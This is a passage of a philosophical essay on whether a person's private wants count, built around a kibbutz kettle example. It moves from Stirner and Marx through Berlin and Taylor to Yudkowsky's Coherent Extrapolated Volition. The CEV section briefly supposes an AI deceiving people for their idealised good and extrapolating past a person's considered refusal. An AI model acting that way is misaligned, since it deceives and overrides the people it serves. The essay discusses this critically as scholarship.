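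However, Feuerbach also uses the human essence to rank people's pleasures. He says that a man with a courtesan satisfies only part of his essence, while a man with a beloved satisfies all of it, so the selfish lover sacrifices something higher to something lower. Stirner asks who it is higher for. Feuerbach had also defended marriage as suited to human beings, and Stirner asks about a person it doesn't suit. Stirner expects Feuerbach to prove that marriage fits the human essence and so must fit this person too. That argument would reinterpret the person's preference, and Stirner is right to object, because a fact about most people is poor evidence about someone who has told us she is different.

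Stirner's own alternative goes too far, though. He claims that nobody ever sacrifices the higher to the lower, because whatever a person chooses is the higher thing for her at that moment. If that were true, nobody could choose badly. But someone who spends her rent money on alcohol may regret it the next morning by her own standards, and we can agree that she chose badly without appealing to a human essence.

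### Egoism and commerce

The socialist Moses Hess attacked Stirner on different grounds in a pamphlet called *The Last Philosophers*. In the passages that Stirner quotes, Hess describes egoism as the life of the animal world, in which creatures devour one another, and says that it has reached its peak in the "shopkeeper's world" of free competition. He concludes that Stirner's ideal is the commercial society that already exists, and if he is right, recommending egoism does not free anyone from that society.

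Stirner replies that people adopted competition because they thought it would benefit everyone, much as hunters may agree to scatter through a forest. Now that most people do badly under it, they have a selfish reason to give it up, and socialists who point this out are also appealing to self-interest. He also denies that the commercial world is egoistic. He says that people in it constantly praise philanthropy and the welfare of humanity, and that most will give up their own advantages for something sacred.

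Hess and the other critics treat egoism as isolation, but Stirner says that a person who withdraws from company is not "a hair more egoistic" than one who stays, because the one who stays still enjoys it. This helps the tea-drinker, since her neighbours go to the dining hall because they like it and so, by this test, are no less self-interested than she is.

This defends Stirner against the charge of recommending greed, but it doesn't tell a badly paid worker how to escape his situation. Even if he stops regarding his employer's property as sacred, he still has to eat, and he may have to go back to work on the same terms. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels centred their reply on this problem.

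### Citizens and members of civil society

Marx had a personal reason to answer Stirner. In his 1843 essay *On the Jewish Question*, he had argued that the modern state splits each person into a citizen, who is an equal member of the sovereign people and concerned with the common good, and a member of civil society, the sphere of work and trade, who pursues private interest and treats other people as means to it. Marx thought the French declarations of the rights of man protected the egoistic side of this split. He compared the liberty they guarantee to a boundary post between two fields, because it separates people rather than uniting them.

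Marx argues that political emancipation frees people as citizens but leaves their political life split from their everyday life. *The Redemption of Saint Max* (Blumenfeld, 2023) quotes his claim that a democracy makes each person sovereign although she is "not yet a real species-being", meaning someone who lives out her shared human nature. For Marx, full human emancipation would come only when people were species-beings in their everyday life and work, and their common life was no longer confined to politics. The essay also quotes Rousseau's account of the legislator, who turns each solitary person into part of a greater whole, as a good description of the abstract political citizen.

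According to Blumenfeld, Stirner was quoting Marx, without naming him, when he complained of a new demand that "I must become a 'real species being'". This may be the first citation of Marx in print. Stirner thought the demand absurd because he was already human, just as the earth is already a planet and nobody sets it the task of being a correct one. In *Stirner's Critics* he similarly argued that any human hand is already fully human, so a pianist who trains hers makes it more her own without making it more human.

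The objection applies more to Marx's wording than to his purpose. "Not yet" does imply that people fall short of what they are. But Marx blames the organisation of society for this, and he asks for a change in how people live and work rather than for each person to try harder to be human. He doesn't make clear what would happen to someone whose wants still differed from other people's after the change. If the kettle belongs to the egoistic side of life, it's hard to tell whether emancipation would give her one or make her stop wanting it.

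Marx and Engels give a better answer in *The German Ideology*, manuscripts they wrote in 1845–46. They deny that communists want to abolish the private individual for the sake of a "general", selfless one. They say communists do not tell people to love one another or to stop being egoists, because either egoism or selflessness can be a necessary way for individuals to assert themselves, depending on the circumstances. Private persons, they argue, create the so-called general interest. Their personal interests develop, against their will, into class interests, which each person then faces as an outside power that may look holy.

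Suppose each shopkeeper in a town wants customers to pay their debts, so they all support courts that enforce contracts. One of them goes bankrupt, and the court takes his shop. The general interest now conflicts with his own, and a preacher may tell him that honouring contracts is a sacred duty. Stirner would tell him to stop believing the preacher. Marx and Engels would point out that the court would have taken his shop whatever he believed, and that the conflict will last as long as people live by this kind of trade.

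This is a strong reply to Stirner's account of where the standard comes from. Marx and Engels also reject premise (3), since they give no reason to treat a private interest as having no weight. But they predict that the opposition between private and general interests will disappear once its material causes do. The kibbutz is an awkward case for this prediction, because its members held property in common and still fought over kettles. A defender could answer that the kibbutz was poor and surrounded by a market economy, and the later spread of kitchenettes gives this answer some support. But Yehuda Ben Gigi, who could no longer visit his friends once his children slept at home, lacked other people's company, and greater production can't guarantee that others will want to spend their evenings as he does.

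Marx and Engels also turn Stirner's charge of abstraction against him. Stirner calls each person "the unique" and says that nothing more can be said about it, because it is a living individual. They answer that he constructed it out of philosophical categories, so it has "a merely conceptual existence" and no body, history or occupation. The manuscript remained unpublished in Stirner's lifetime and he never replied to it, but *Stirner's Critics* contains the beginnings of a reply. It says that "unique" works like the name Ludwig, which picks out a man without describing him. This is a fair defence of the word, but if "unique" doesn't describe a person, calling her unique implies nothing about how she should live. When Stirner says that she is an owner and should take what she needs, he is describing her and has to defend the description.

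### How much Marx conceded

In one English edition of *The German Ideology*, 347 of the 542 pages are about Stirner. In *Egoism and Class Consciousness*, Whyman (2022) asks why Marx and Engels wrote so much about an obscure philosopher. He argues that they largely agreed with Stirner's attack on ideals and his emphasis on self-interest, but thought he had misunderstood both. Stirner expects material life to change once people drop their ideals, whereas Marx and Engels think those ideals arise from how people live. Stirner also sees communism as a sacrifice of the individual to society, but Marx and Engels came to see it as something workers would choose out of self-interest.

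Whyman quotes a November 1844 letter in which Engels tells Marx that Stirner's egoism must turn at once into communism, and that "we are communists out of egoism also". On this view, capitalism exploits each worker, so each has a selfish interest in ending it, and workers could end it by withdrawing their labour together. Whyman takes this to be the mature position too, and disagrees with the scholar Paul Thomas, who thinks Marx opposed Stirner with a more social picture of the self.

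This argument has a gap if self-interest means concern for one's own gains and losses. Suppose 100 workers are deciding whether to strike. Each striker loses 5 and adds 0.2 to every worker's gain. If all of them strike, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. But a worker who stays at her machine while the other 99 strike gains 19.8 and loses nothing. Everyone is better off if all strike than if nobody does, yet each does better by leaving the strike to the others. Marx and Engels write of a "necessary solidarity" in the free development of all, which may close the gap but also brings them closer to Thomas's reading. Stirner could close it too, by saying that a worker may care about her companions, though nothing in his theory requires her to.

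Blumenfeld argues that Marx conceded more, accepting Stirner's critique of the human being and building it into his own theory. The best evidence is a passage in which Marx and Engels say that Marx's essays of 1843–44 used "philosophical phraseology" such as "human essence" and "species". Later in the manuscript they treat "human" and "inhuman" as labels that a society produces. "Human" describes the normal way of meeting needs at a given stage of production, and "inhuman" describes the position of people shut out of it and their rebellion against it. Blumenfeld adds that the manuscript repeatedly describes communism as the free development of individuals.

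In the passage about phraseology, Marx and Engels grudgingly admit that their old words gave German theorists an excuse to misunderstand "the real trend of thought". They give up the vocabulary but insist that the underlying argument was sound. The new treatment of "inhuman" is better evidence for Blumenfeld's view because it changes the theory. When a society calls someone inhuman, Marx now asks what that society prevents her from doing, rather than how far she is from her essence. It is harder to show that Stirner caused the change, since Marx was also breaking with Feuerbach for his own reasons.

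### Stirner's own ideal

Marx and Engels point out that Stirner objects to measuring people against an ideal but does so himself. He says that a miser who gives up everything for money is not a proper egoist, because a single passion possesses him. Marx and Engels reply that this makes ordinary selfish people fall short of the "concept" and "calling" of the egoist, just as Stirner's opponents made them fall short of the ideal of Man.

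David Leopold, who edited the Cambridge edition of Stirner's book, is more sympathetic and argues that Stirner rejects moral obligation but not all values. Stirner thinks well of people who govern themselves and never hand over their judgment to a person, cause or passion, and he thinks less of everyone else. This is an ideal of character, and a reasonable one to hold. It can also be consistent with his rejection of moral obligation, if he is only recommending a way of life and does not claim that anyone has a duty to follow it.

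Stirner's view becomes a problem when he explains away people who live differently. A kibbutz member might enjoy a kettle but give it up because she believes in the common life. In *Stirner's Critics*, he calls such a person a "duped" egoist, who serves an alien interest only because she hopes to get some pleasure from it. Some members may have been like that, but this one says that she cares about the community. Stirner reinterprets her preference by telling her that she really cares about something else, just as the tea-drinker's neighbours reinterpreted hers.

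### Rights against a majority

In *Politics of the Ego*, the political theorist Newman (2002) uses Stirner to argue against John Rawls and other defenders of liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not favour one view of the good life. Newman argues that a neutral state still depends on a rational, industrious and self-reliant sort of person. Stirner had pointed to the vagrants, prostitutes and ruined gamblers whom respectable citizens excluded. Newman adds the unemployed, drug addicts and psychiatric patients of modern societies, who face fines, benefit cuts or confinement. He also quotes Stirner's remark that curing criminals is only the reverse side of punishing them, because the healer treats the crime as the offender's sin against his own health.

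This is a good criticism of rights and benefits that depend on good behaviour. If an office stops a man's payments because he will not look for work, it is enforcing a view of how people should live, and it ought to defend that view openly. The criticism is much weaker against rights that only stop a majority from interfering. A rule that the assembly may not vote on what members keep in their rooms does not depend on what those members are like. Stirner complained that under equal rights the state "has no regard for my person". For a member who wants to make tea in her room, this is an advantage, because nobody may ask whether she is shy before letting her boil water.

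Newman wants to keep individual rights, but he thinks they depend on relations of power and that their status is always open to question. He calls Stirner's position a kind of "hyper-liberalism", since Stirner complains that liberalism allows too little freedom. Two worries carry over to protective rights. The first is that somebody has to decide who may hold them, and a psychiatric patient whom doctors declare incompetent can lose most of them at once. The second is that rights need enforcement. Stirner says that his freedom is complete only when it is his "might", and a right to a kettle gives little protection if the assembly can repeal it by the same vote that would have banned kettles. But if the right is to survive an angry majority, some people must be willing to defend a woman whose company they may not enjoy, and it is hard to explain from Stirner's egoism why they should.

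### The strong and the weak

In *The Ego and Its Own*, property is whatever a person has the power to keep. Stirner says he will not "step shyly back" from another person's property, and invites others to treat his the same way. If a stronger neighbour takes a woman's kettle, she can try to take it back. But she can't say he has wronged her, because Stirner recognises no common standard that he could have broken.

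Stirner's alternative to a society held together by duty is the union of egoists, an association that people keep up only while each of them gets something from it. Hess asked to see one, and in *Stirner's Critics* Stirner tells him to look out of his window, where some children may be playing. His other examples are two lovers, and friends who go to a tavern because they all feel like it. Hess had also objected that history was already full of egoistic unions, which had produced slavery and serfdom. Stirner answers that slaves never joined for their own benefit, so a slave society is not a union of egoists. He adds that nobody will be able to live off other people once those people refuse to be foolish enough to allow it.

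This is a partial answer. It helps people whose only weakness is that they are deceived or divided. Stirner says that labourers have enormous power and would need only to stop work and treat the product as their own, and he may be right about a large workforce that its employers can't replace. The union also suits relationships that duty has kept going after both people have lost interest in them. But a slave who knows that his master exploits him is still a slave if the master has the guns. Stirner can deny that this is a union of egoists, but that doesn't help the slave. A baby, a severely ill person or one unpopular member of a kibbutz may have nothing that the strong need, and so no way to stop the strong from mistreating them.

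Stirner argues that guilt comes from reverence. In his example, a European who kills a crocodile feels no guilt, while an ancient Egyptian who killed one, even in self-defence, would have sinned because he held the animal sacred. The example also raises a difficulty for Stirner, because the same reverence makes the crocodile safer with the Egyptian than with the European.

Stirner can say that strong people often care about weak ones. His egoism allows love and friendship, and it allows someone to rush into a fire to save a stranger without thinking of himself. But anyone who wants other people's concern must, he says, win it rather than beg for respect in the name of a sacred humanity. This puts people who are dull or disliked at a disadvantage. He replies that morality has done no better, since Christians have preached love for nearly two thousand years and socialists still complain that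 workers fare worse than ancient slaves. That is a good reason not to rely on preaching. Still, a common standard gives bystanders a reason to help someone they take no interest in, and she can appeal to that reason when she asks for help.

Most of the value of Stirner's criticism does not depend on his egoism. He is right that a description true of every human being does not give anyone the task of becoming more human. He is also right that people who call a want private or egoistic have often only compared it with something they revere, without giving a reason to ignore it. These points count against premises (2) and (3), and the tea-drinker can accept both while agreeing that her neighbours' wants limit what she may do. But to use them in her own defence, she has to say that her wish should count in a conflict even if she is weak and nobody likes her. Stirner can't offer her that claim,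 because it is a common standard that would also bind the stronger neighbour who wants her kettle.

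## What a person would really want

The tea-drinker's neighbours could agree that her wishes count, however weak or unpopular she is, and still dispute what she wishes for. They might say that she asks for a kettle but really wants company. People do sometimes ask for things they don't want, so their claim is not absurd. But it is hard to say how far someone else may correct her wishes before those wishes stop being hers.

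### Berlin's two selves

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning against such corrections in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguishes negative liberty, the area within which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, which begins with the wish to be one's own master. Berlin does not object to that wish, but he thinks a series of changes in its meaning made it an excuse for tyranny.

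The series starts with a metaphor. A woman who is nobody's slave may still feel like a slave to her passions, and people who overcome a passion often describe this as liberation. That suggests two selves, a rational one that ought to be in charge and an "empirical" one whose passing desires need discipline. Someone then identifies the rational self with something larger than the person, such as a tribe, a church or a state. Finally, this larger body forces its members to obey and describes the result as their own higher freedom. On the kibbutz, the neighbours might recall that the tea-drinker once resolved to be more sociable. They conclude that her better self wants company and that the community embodies this better self, so they treat the confiscation of her kettle as her own decision.

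Berlin agrees that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justifiable, and that they might not resist if they were wiser. But he objects when the coercer claims that they have already chosen what he is forcing on them. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it equates what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. These are different, since a woman who would accept a job in Oslo if she spoke Norwegian has not accepted it, and the employer can't hold her to a contract.

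The step from a person's wishes to those of a larger whole, such as the state, is also unsupported. Someone who smokes and wishes she didn't has two conflicting wishes, but the conflict doesn't make either of them the state's. A collectivist could offer a separate argument for that step, but no argument can make a hypothetical choice an actual one. The coercer needs the choice to be actual, because otherwise he has to admit that he is coercing her.

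The impersonation also leads the neighbours from reinterpreting what the tea-drinker wants to dismissing it. Once they decide that her hidden self is, in Berlin's words, "the only self that deserves to have its wishes taken into account", they can ignore everything she says. They have then reached premise (3) of the erasure argument, that her private wants have no weight, without calling her selfish.

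But Berlin also sees a problem with simply going by what people now wish. He points out that if freedom were the ability to do as one wishes, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want what he allows. So Berlin also needs a way to criticise present wants, which his attack on the idea of a real self doesn't provide.

### Taylor's reply

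In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, the philosopher Charles Taylor answered Berlin's followers by arguing that people themselves regard some of their desires as obstacles. RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) retells his example of a man whose spiteful outbursts keep him from a full relationship with someone he loves. Nobody is interfering with him, so Hobbes and Hayek would say he lacks an ability rather than a freedom. But he thinks the relationship matters, and he would lose nothing he values if the spite went away.

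Taylor concludes that a person is not the final authority on whether she is free, because she can be mistaken about which of her purposes matter most. He treats who may correct her as a separate question. A wise friend who knows her well may be able to advise her, he says, but no official body could have a doctrine or technique for doing so, because people differ in what fulfils them.

*O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?*, a Portuguese-language article on the dispute, argues that Taylor's account leads to the very problems Berlin described. That is a reasonable fear about how officials would use the account, since they may not share Taylor's modesty. But the spiteful man's spite is a mistake by his own standard, whereas Berlin's impersonator relies on a purpose that his victim denies having. If the tea-drinker has told her friends that she hates how shyness keeps her in her room,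 they can remind her of it. Otherwise, Taylor gives them a reason to ask her about it, but not to overrule her answer.

### The poisoned glass

Philosophers have tried to state this kind of correction more exactly. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of orange juice without knowing that it is poisoned. She wants this glass because she wants a drink, wants to stay alive, and believes the juice is safe. If we correct her false belief and leave her other wants alone, she wants a different glass. That is her idealised preference, meaning what she would want under improved conditions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page about what a very powerful AI should do, uses a similar case to explain what helping someone involves.

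The correction changes none of her aims, and she can confirm it once someone tells her about the poison. It also doesn't assume that everyone wants to live. If she had intended to poison herself, learning about the poison would not have changed her choice. Still, she is reaching for this glass, so a bystander who knocks it out of her hand acts against her choice. The danger and the lack of time justify him. If he had more time, he should warn her instead.

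Correcting someone's reasoning is harder. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that an AI assume some rules of rational preference and not merely copy what people do. For instance, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, the AI can infer without asking that she prefers A to C. This works well unless her preferences run in a circle, as in Arbital's example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The same inference implies that she prefers onions to mushrooms as well as mushrooms to onions, and consistency alone can't settle which preference she should give up. One of Arbital's suggestions is that the AI let her choose her own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

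Peter Railton took the idea further in "Facts and Values" (1986), proposing that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances, and reasoned without error. The informed self is an adviser rather than a model to imitate. For example, she doesn't need a map because she knows the way, but she would want her actual self to carry one. In another paper of the same year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

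In Railton's account, each person has their own adviser, who starts from that person's body, temperament and concerns. The tea-drinker's adviser may know that an hour alone makes her better company afterwards, and recommend that she drink her tea by herself. Her neighbour's adviser may recommend that he have his tea with other people, because he becomes gloomy when he is alone.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also asks what a fully rational version of a person would advise, but he claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not, he thinks, nobody has reasons of the kind we ordinarily talk about. On this view, a person's initial desires cannot determine which desires she would have if she were fully rational, since everyone would converge on the same ones.

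Smith's view leaves room for individual tastes. He counts them among a person's circumstances, so all rational agents might agree that people who like to drink tea alone should have kettles. If someone's view of how to live still differs from everyone else's after full reflection, though, Smith has to say either that somebody has reasoned badly or that there were no reasons to find. His evidence for convergence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. But people who argue with one another often share an upbringing, and some give in because they are tired or outnumbered, so this is weak evidence that everybody would end up agreeing.

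### Ranking whole lives

Railton doesn't need convergence, but his adviser still has to compare all the lives a person might lead. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could do this from a single informed viewpoint. A description of a life often leaves out what it is like to live it, so the adviser would need to experience each one. If she lives them in turn, her memories of the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who does not know what other options society offers. Nobody who remembers city life can have that experience. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. She would still have to rank the lives from some point of view, and each life may look different from that point of view than it did while she was living it.

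Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people take in information through their own personalities, so what someone finds vivid or worth caring about depends on her temperament. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would therefore be a very different sort of person from the tea-drinker, who could reasonably ask why the adviser's verdict should have authority over her.

Sobel also worried that a vastly superior adviser might regard the original person's life as we regard life after severe brain damage, and recommend ending it. A reader commenting on Arbital's page suggests limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed instead of hopeless. That probably helps with Sobel's worry about death, but it doesn't give the adviser a way to compare the Amish life with the city one. None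 of these objections applies to the poisoned glass, because nobody has to rank lives in that case.

### Wants that adapt

People often come to want what they can get, which is the best reason not to take their stated wants at face value. Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this unintended change from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

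In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women near Mahabubnagar in southern India who were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme began discussing their situation with them, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not consider their lives unhealthy. Such a view of one's own life is harder to correct than a mistake about a glass of juice. If officials had asked these women what they wanted, they might have asked for very little. An institution that serves only stated wants would then do least for the people in greatest need.

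The charge of paternalism is that outsiders can use this diagnosis against anyone whose life they dislike. Uma Narayan made a version of this charge in "Minds of Their Own" (2002), about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who wear the veil. Many of them knew that veiling was uncomfortable and restricted where they could go, but they also saw advantages in it and would have lost a great deal by refusing. Narayan describes them as bargaining with the constraints on them. Someone who makes the best of bad options does not have a distorted mind, and an official who bans the veil takes away what these women bargained for without improving their alternatives.

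This objection is stronger against overriding people's choices than against doubting what they say. Nobody had to decide what the women near Mahabubnagar really wanted before building them a well, because they could have ignored it. Elster similarly argues that if a person wants to do something, and is free both to do it and not to do it, her want can't merely be an adjustment to necessity. So the way to find out whether a preference is adaptive is usually to add options and let the person choose.

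On the kibbutz, the neighbours' preferences may have adapted to the rules. Kettles are forbidden, so a member who says she has never wanted one might be adapting, while the tea-drinker still wants what she can't have. Elster notes that people can also want things because they are forbidden, so the tea-drinker might lose interest in tea once kettles were allowed. Allowing them for a while would test both possibilities.

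### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied idealisation to everyone at once. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what goal people should give a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He did not trust programmers to write a list of moral principles, since they would get some wrong and leave out most of what people care about. He proposed instead that the machine work out what humanity would want and start by doing it, even if humanity would want to replace the whole arrangement.

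The machine would extrapolate each person's "volition". In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B. In the full proposal, the machine would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says Steve is dangerous. A model of Fred's mind shows that he is acting from hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Like Taylor, he relies on a standard that Fred already accepts.

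Yudkowsky wants the machine to become more cautious as an extrapolation becomes less secure. He calls unpredictability in what a person would want "spread", self-contradiction "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now "distance". Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

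The machine acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly, and few strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes would depend on decisions they have not yet made, the machine leaves the options open, and if it can find no coherent wish, it should shut down safely. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from extermination, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the extermination and not interfere with the toppings.

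This would protect the tea-drinker as long as humanity has no coherent objection to solitary tea, but it would not give her a right to it. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that a coherent 80 per cent would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to write in a bill of rights because he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also refuses to start with each individual's separate volition. He argues that a collective process could later choose an individualist world, whereas an individualist process would permanently fix its rules for how people affect each other.

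That argument is weaker than it looks, because a collective process can also make changes that nobody can reverse. If a majority disenfranchised everyone else in the first round, the others would have no vote in the second. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also partly withdrew his cautious rules about coherence. He now thought they might make the initial arrangement too hard to replace, and that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite it entirely. He gave up some of the dissenters' protection to make change easier.

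### Comparison with the general will

| | Rousseau's general will | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose will it is | Citizens of one state | All living human beings |
| What each person contributes | An opinion about the common interest | Her own wishes after extrapolation |
| What settles the matter | A vote, closer to unanimity on serious questions | The strength and clarity of agreement |
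| What it may decide | General laws only | Anything on which the wishes cohere |
| Who finds the answer | The assembly | A machine that models people's minds |
| What defeat implies | The outvoted citizen mistook the general will | The dissenter need not change her mind |

The proposal is closer in scope to Diderot's general will, which belongs to the whole species. Yudkowsky does not have to answer Rousseau's objection to Diderot, because he allows the machine to report that humanity wants nothing coherent. He still has a reason for hope, similar to Rousseau's pluses and minuses. The wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, but the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

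Yudkowsky is more honest with a dissenter than Rousseau is. He says the extrapolated result would have no moral authority, and that he would not be under "the slightest obligation" to change his opinions to fit it. The tea-drinker could lose without anyone telling her she had willed her defeat. Yudkowsky is not quite consistent, since on the same page he calls it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition.

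Yudkowsky's rule for how people should help each other is close to Taylor's. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky exempts the machine from this rule because a sufficiently powerful servant can kill someone by granting a foolish wish. That is a good reason for the machine to refuse deadly requests, but not for it to extrapolate past Fred's considered refusal on other subjects.

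Rousseau's citizens at least cast their own votes and could recount them. For the machine, the main safeguard Yudkowsky considers is a "Last Judge", one person who sees the predicted outcome and can only accept or reject it. The individual may even disappear from the calculation, because Yudkowsky says the machine is meant to extrapolate the will of a population, and most details of particular minds may not matter. He would like to know that his own choices had played a part, but guesses that this is "not necessary for CEV to work" (CEV is the usual abbreviation for his proposal).

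### Later criticism

Yudkowsky has since become more cautious. On a 2016 Arbital page, he describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at a powerful AI and suggests that people might agree to try it later. He also mentions a "parliamentary" way of settling conflicts, adapted from an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for the extrapolated people negotiate. A small group that cared intensely about animals could concentrate its influence on protecting them.

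In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg, a critic of such proposals, describes a serious flaw in this parliament. If negotiations fail, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of delegates sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that ordinary delegates value a good future at 1, no future at 0 and the sadists' future at −100. To an ordinary delegate, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. She would rather have no future at all than face it, so the sadists can demand almost anything in return for a deal. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that CEV was probably not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

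Cederborg suggests exploring a rule that would let the AI consider a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of its being considered. This would exclude the sadists' preferences. It would protect the tea-drinker less, because her neighbours sincerely believe that company is good for her, so their preference would pass the test. They could also say that their preference is about the dining hall, not her.

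In January 2025, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg went further and argued that the very idea of building an AI that does what a group wants is flawed. This seems too strong, since a group can adopt rules that give each member a veto over some matters, and the flaw he found belongs to a particular starting point for negotiation. He is more persuasive in the discussion that followed, where he argues that people can't leave a clever AI to choose the rule for combining their views. They disagree about how to settle disagreements, so the AI would already need such a rule to choose one.

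Other writers reject the search for a single answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that AI must help humanity discover a hidden goal, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky would not be much troubled if people diverged only on tastes such as pizza, but if they diverge on most things that matter, CEV can give an AI little guidance.

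*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity would endorse some well-meant deception, a machine following CEV would deceive people. The paper wants minimum requirements for accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes cannot override. The honesty requirement would help the tea-drinker, because a machine bound by it might still refuse her a kettle but could not tell her that she had chosen to go without one.

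*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the problem of adaptive preferences for machines that serve people's stated wants. People partly form their preferences while using a system, so measuring their satisfaction can't show whether the system respects those preferences or has trained people to want what it supplies. Berlin's example of the tyrant raises the same problem, which is the strongest argument for some idealisation. But someone must decide which influences to remove, and Yudkowsky, in his phrase "grown up farther together", counts social influence as part of the improvement. A tea-drinker who had grown up farther together with her neighbours might stop wanting to drink tea alone, and we couldn't tell from the extrapolation whether she had learned something or given in.

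### Whose starting point remains

A correction keeps a person's starting point when it works from aims she already has and she can check the result. Telling the thirsty woman about the poison does this, as does reminding the spiteful man that he values his relationship. So does giving someone more options to test whether her preference is adaptive, provided she may turn them down. Railton's adviser also starts from the individual, but Sobel and Rosati give good reasons to distrust the adviser's ranking of whole lives, because the adviser may by then have a different personality.

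Smith also begins with actual people, but he requires them to converge, so individuals keep only their own tastes and circumstances. Berlin's collective self does not start from the person at all. CEV falls between these because it starts from everyone's wishes but acts only on the ones that cohere. A person keeps her unusual wishes unless other people's wishes jointly oppose them.

Yudkowsky also considered what programmers might try if extrapolating from actual people produced something terrible. One option was to extrapolate instead from "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. The tea-drinker's wish for an hour alone would then affect the result only if the programmers happened to give the generic human the same wish.

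## Impartial morality and the particular person

Utilitarians ask how a decision affects each actual person, rather than a generic human, then add up everyone's gains and losses and choose whatever gives the largest total. A wish for solitude counts on the same terms as a wish for company. This seems to be a good answer to the erasure argument, which depends on private wants having no weight in a conflict. Several philosophers have argued that weighing wants this way still leaves out the person who has them.

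### The impartial spectator

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) traces the utilitarian sum to the impartial spectator, a figure he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. This spectator has no stake in the outcome, knows all the relevant facts and has perfect sympathy. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn and feels what that person would feel. His approval of an arrangement matches the total balance of pleasure over pain he has felt, so he approves most strongly of the arrangement with the largest balance.

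Suppose a ban on kettles reduces the tea-drinker's satisfaction by 10 units, and each of eleven neighbours gains 1 because the dining hall is livelier. The spectator feels one loss of 10 and eleven gains of 1. Total satisfaction rises by 1, so he approves of the ban.

If one person had all twelve experiences, this would be a sensible bargain. Rawls quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who asked why he may choose the pain of the dentist's chair to spare himself a toothache, but may not choose a similar pain for Jones if nothing else will spare Robinson one. Rawls's answer is that Jones and Robinson are different people, so Jones would bear the pain without getting the relief. In the same way, the spectator gets the surplus of 1 that justifies the ban by subtracting the tea-drinker's loss from other people's gains. Rawls thinks utilitarians take a rule of prudence for one person and apply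 it to a society as if its members were one person. He concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call the idea behind this objection the separateness of persons, meaning that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, because they live different lives.

This complaint differs from Stirner's, because nobody excluded the tea-drinker's wish or called it egoism. Her wish changed the total by 10, more than anyone else's did, but it was outweighed. If the ban had made her worse off by 12, or if she had had only nine neighbours, letting her keep the kettle would have come out ahead by 1.

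Rawls's own theory excludes more preferences than utilitarianism does. If some people enjoy seeing others have less liberty, a utilitarian has to count that enjoyment and hope that something else outweighs it. Rawls gives it no weight, because it conflicts with principles of equal liberty that he thinks people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. He excludes the wish because of what it would do to other people, not because it is private.

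### Equal weight

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, denied that adding up interests ignores anybody. *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes his reply that concern for a person means seeking her good, and equal concern for all means giving "equal weight to their interests". *Separate people have independent value* goes further and claims that a view fully respects separate persons only if it implies that five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one. That is a good point against anyone who thinks the fifth death adds nothing. The eleven neighbours are separate people too, and they could complain if the assembly ignored their pleasures because each was small.

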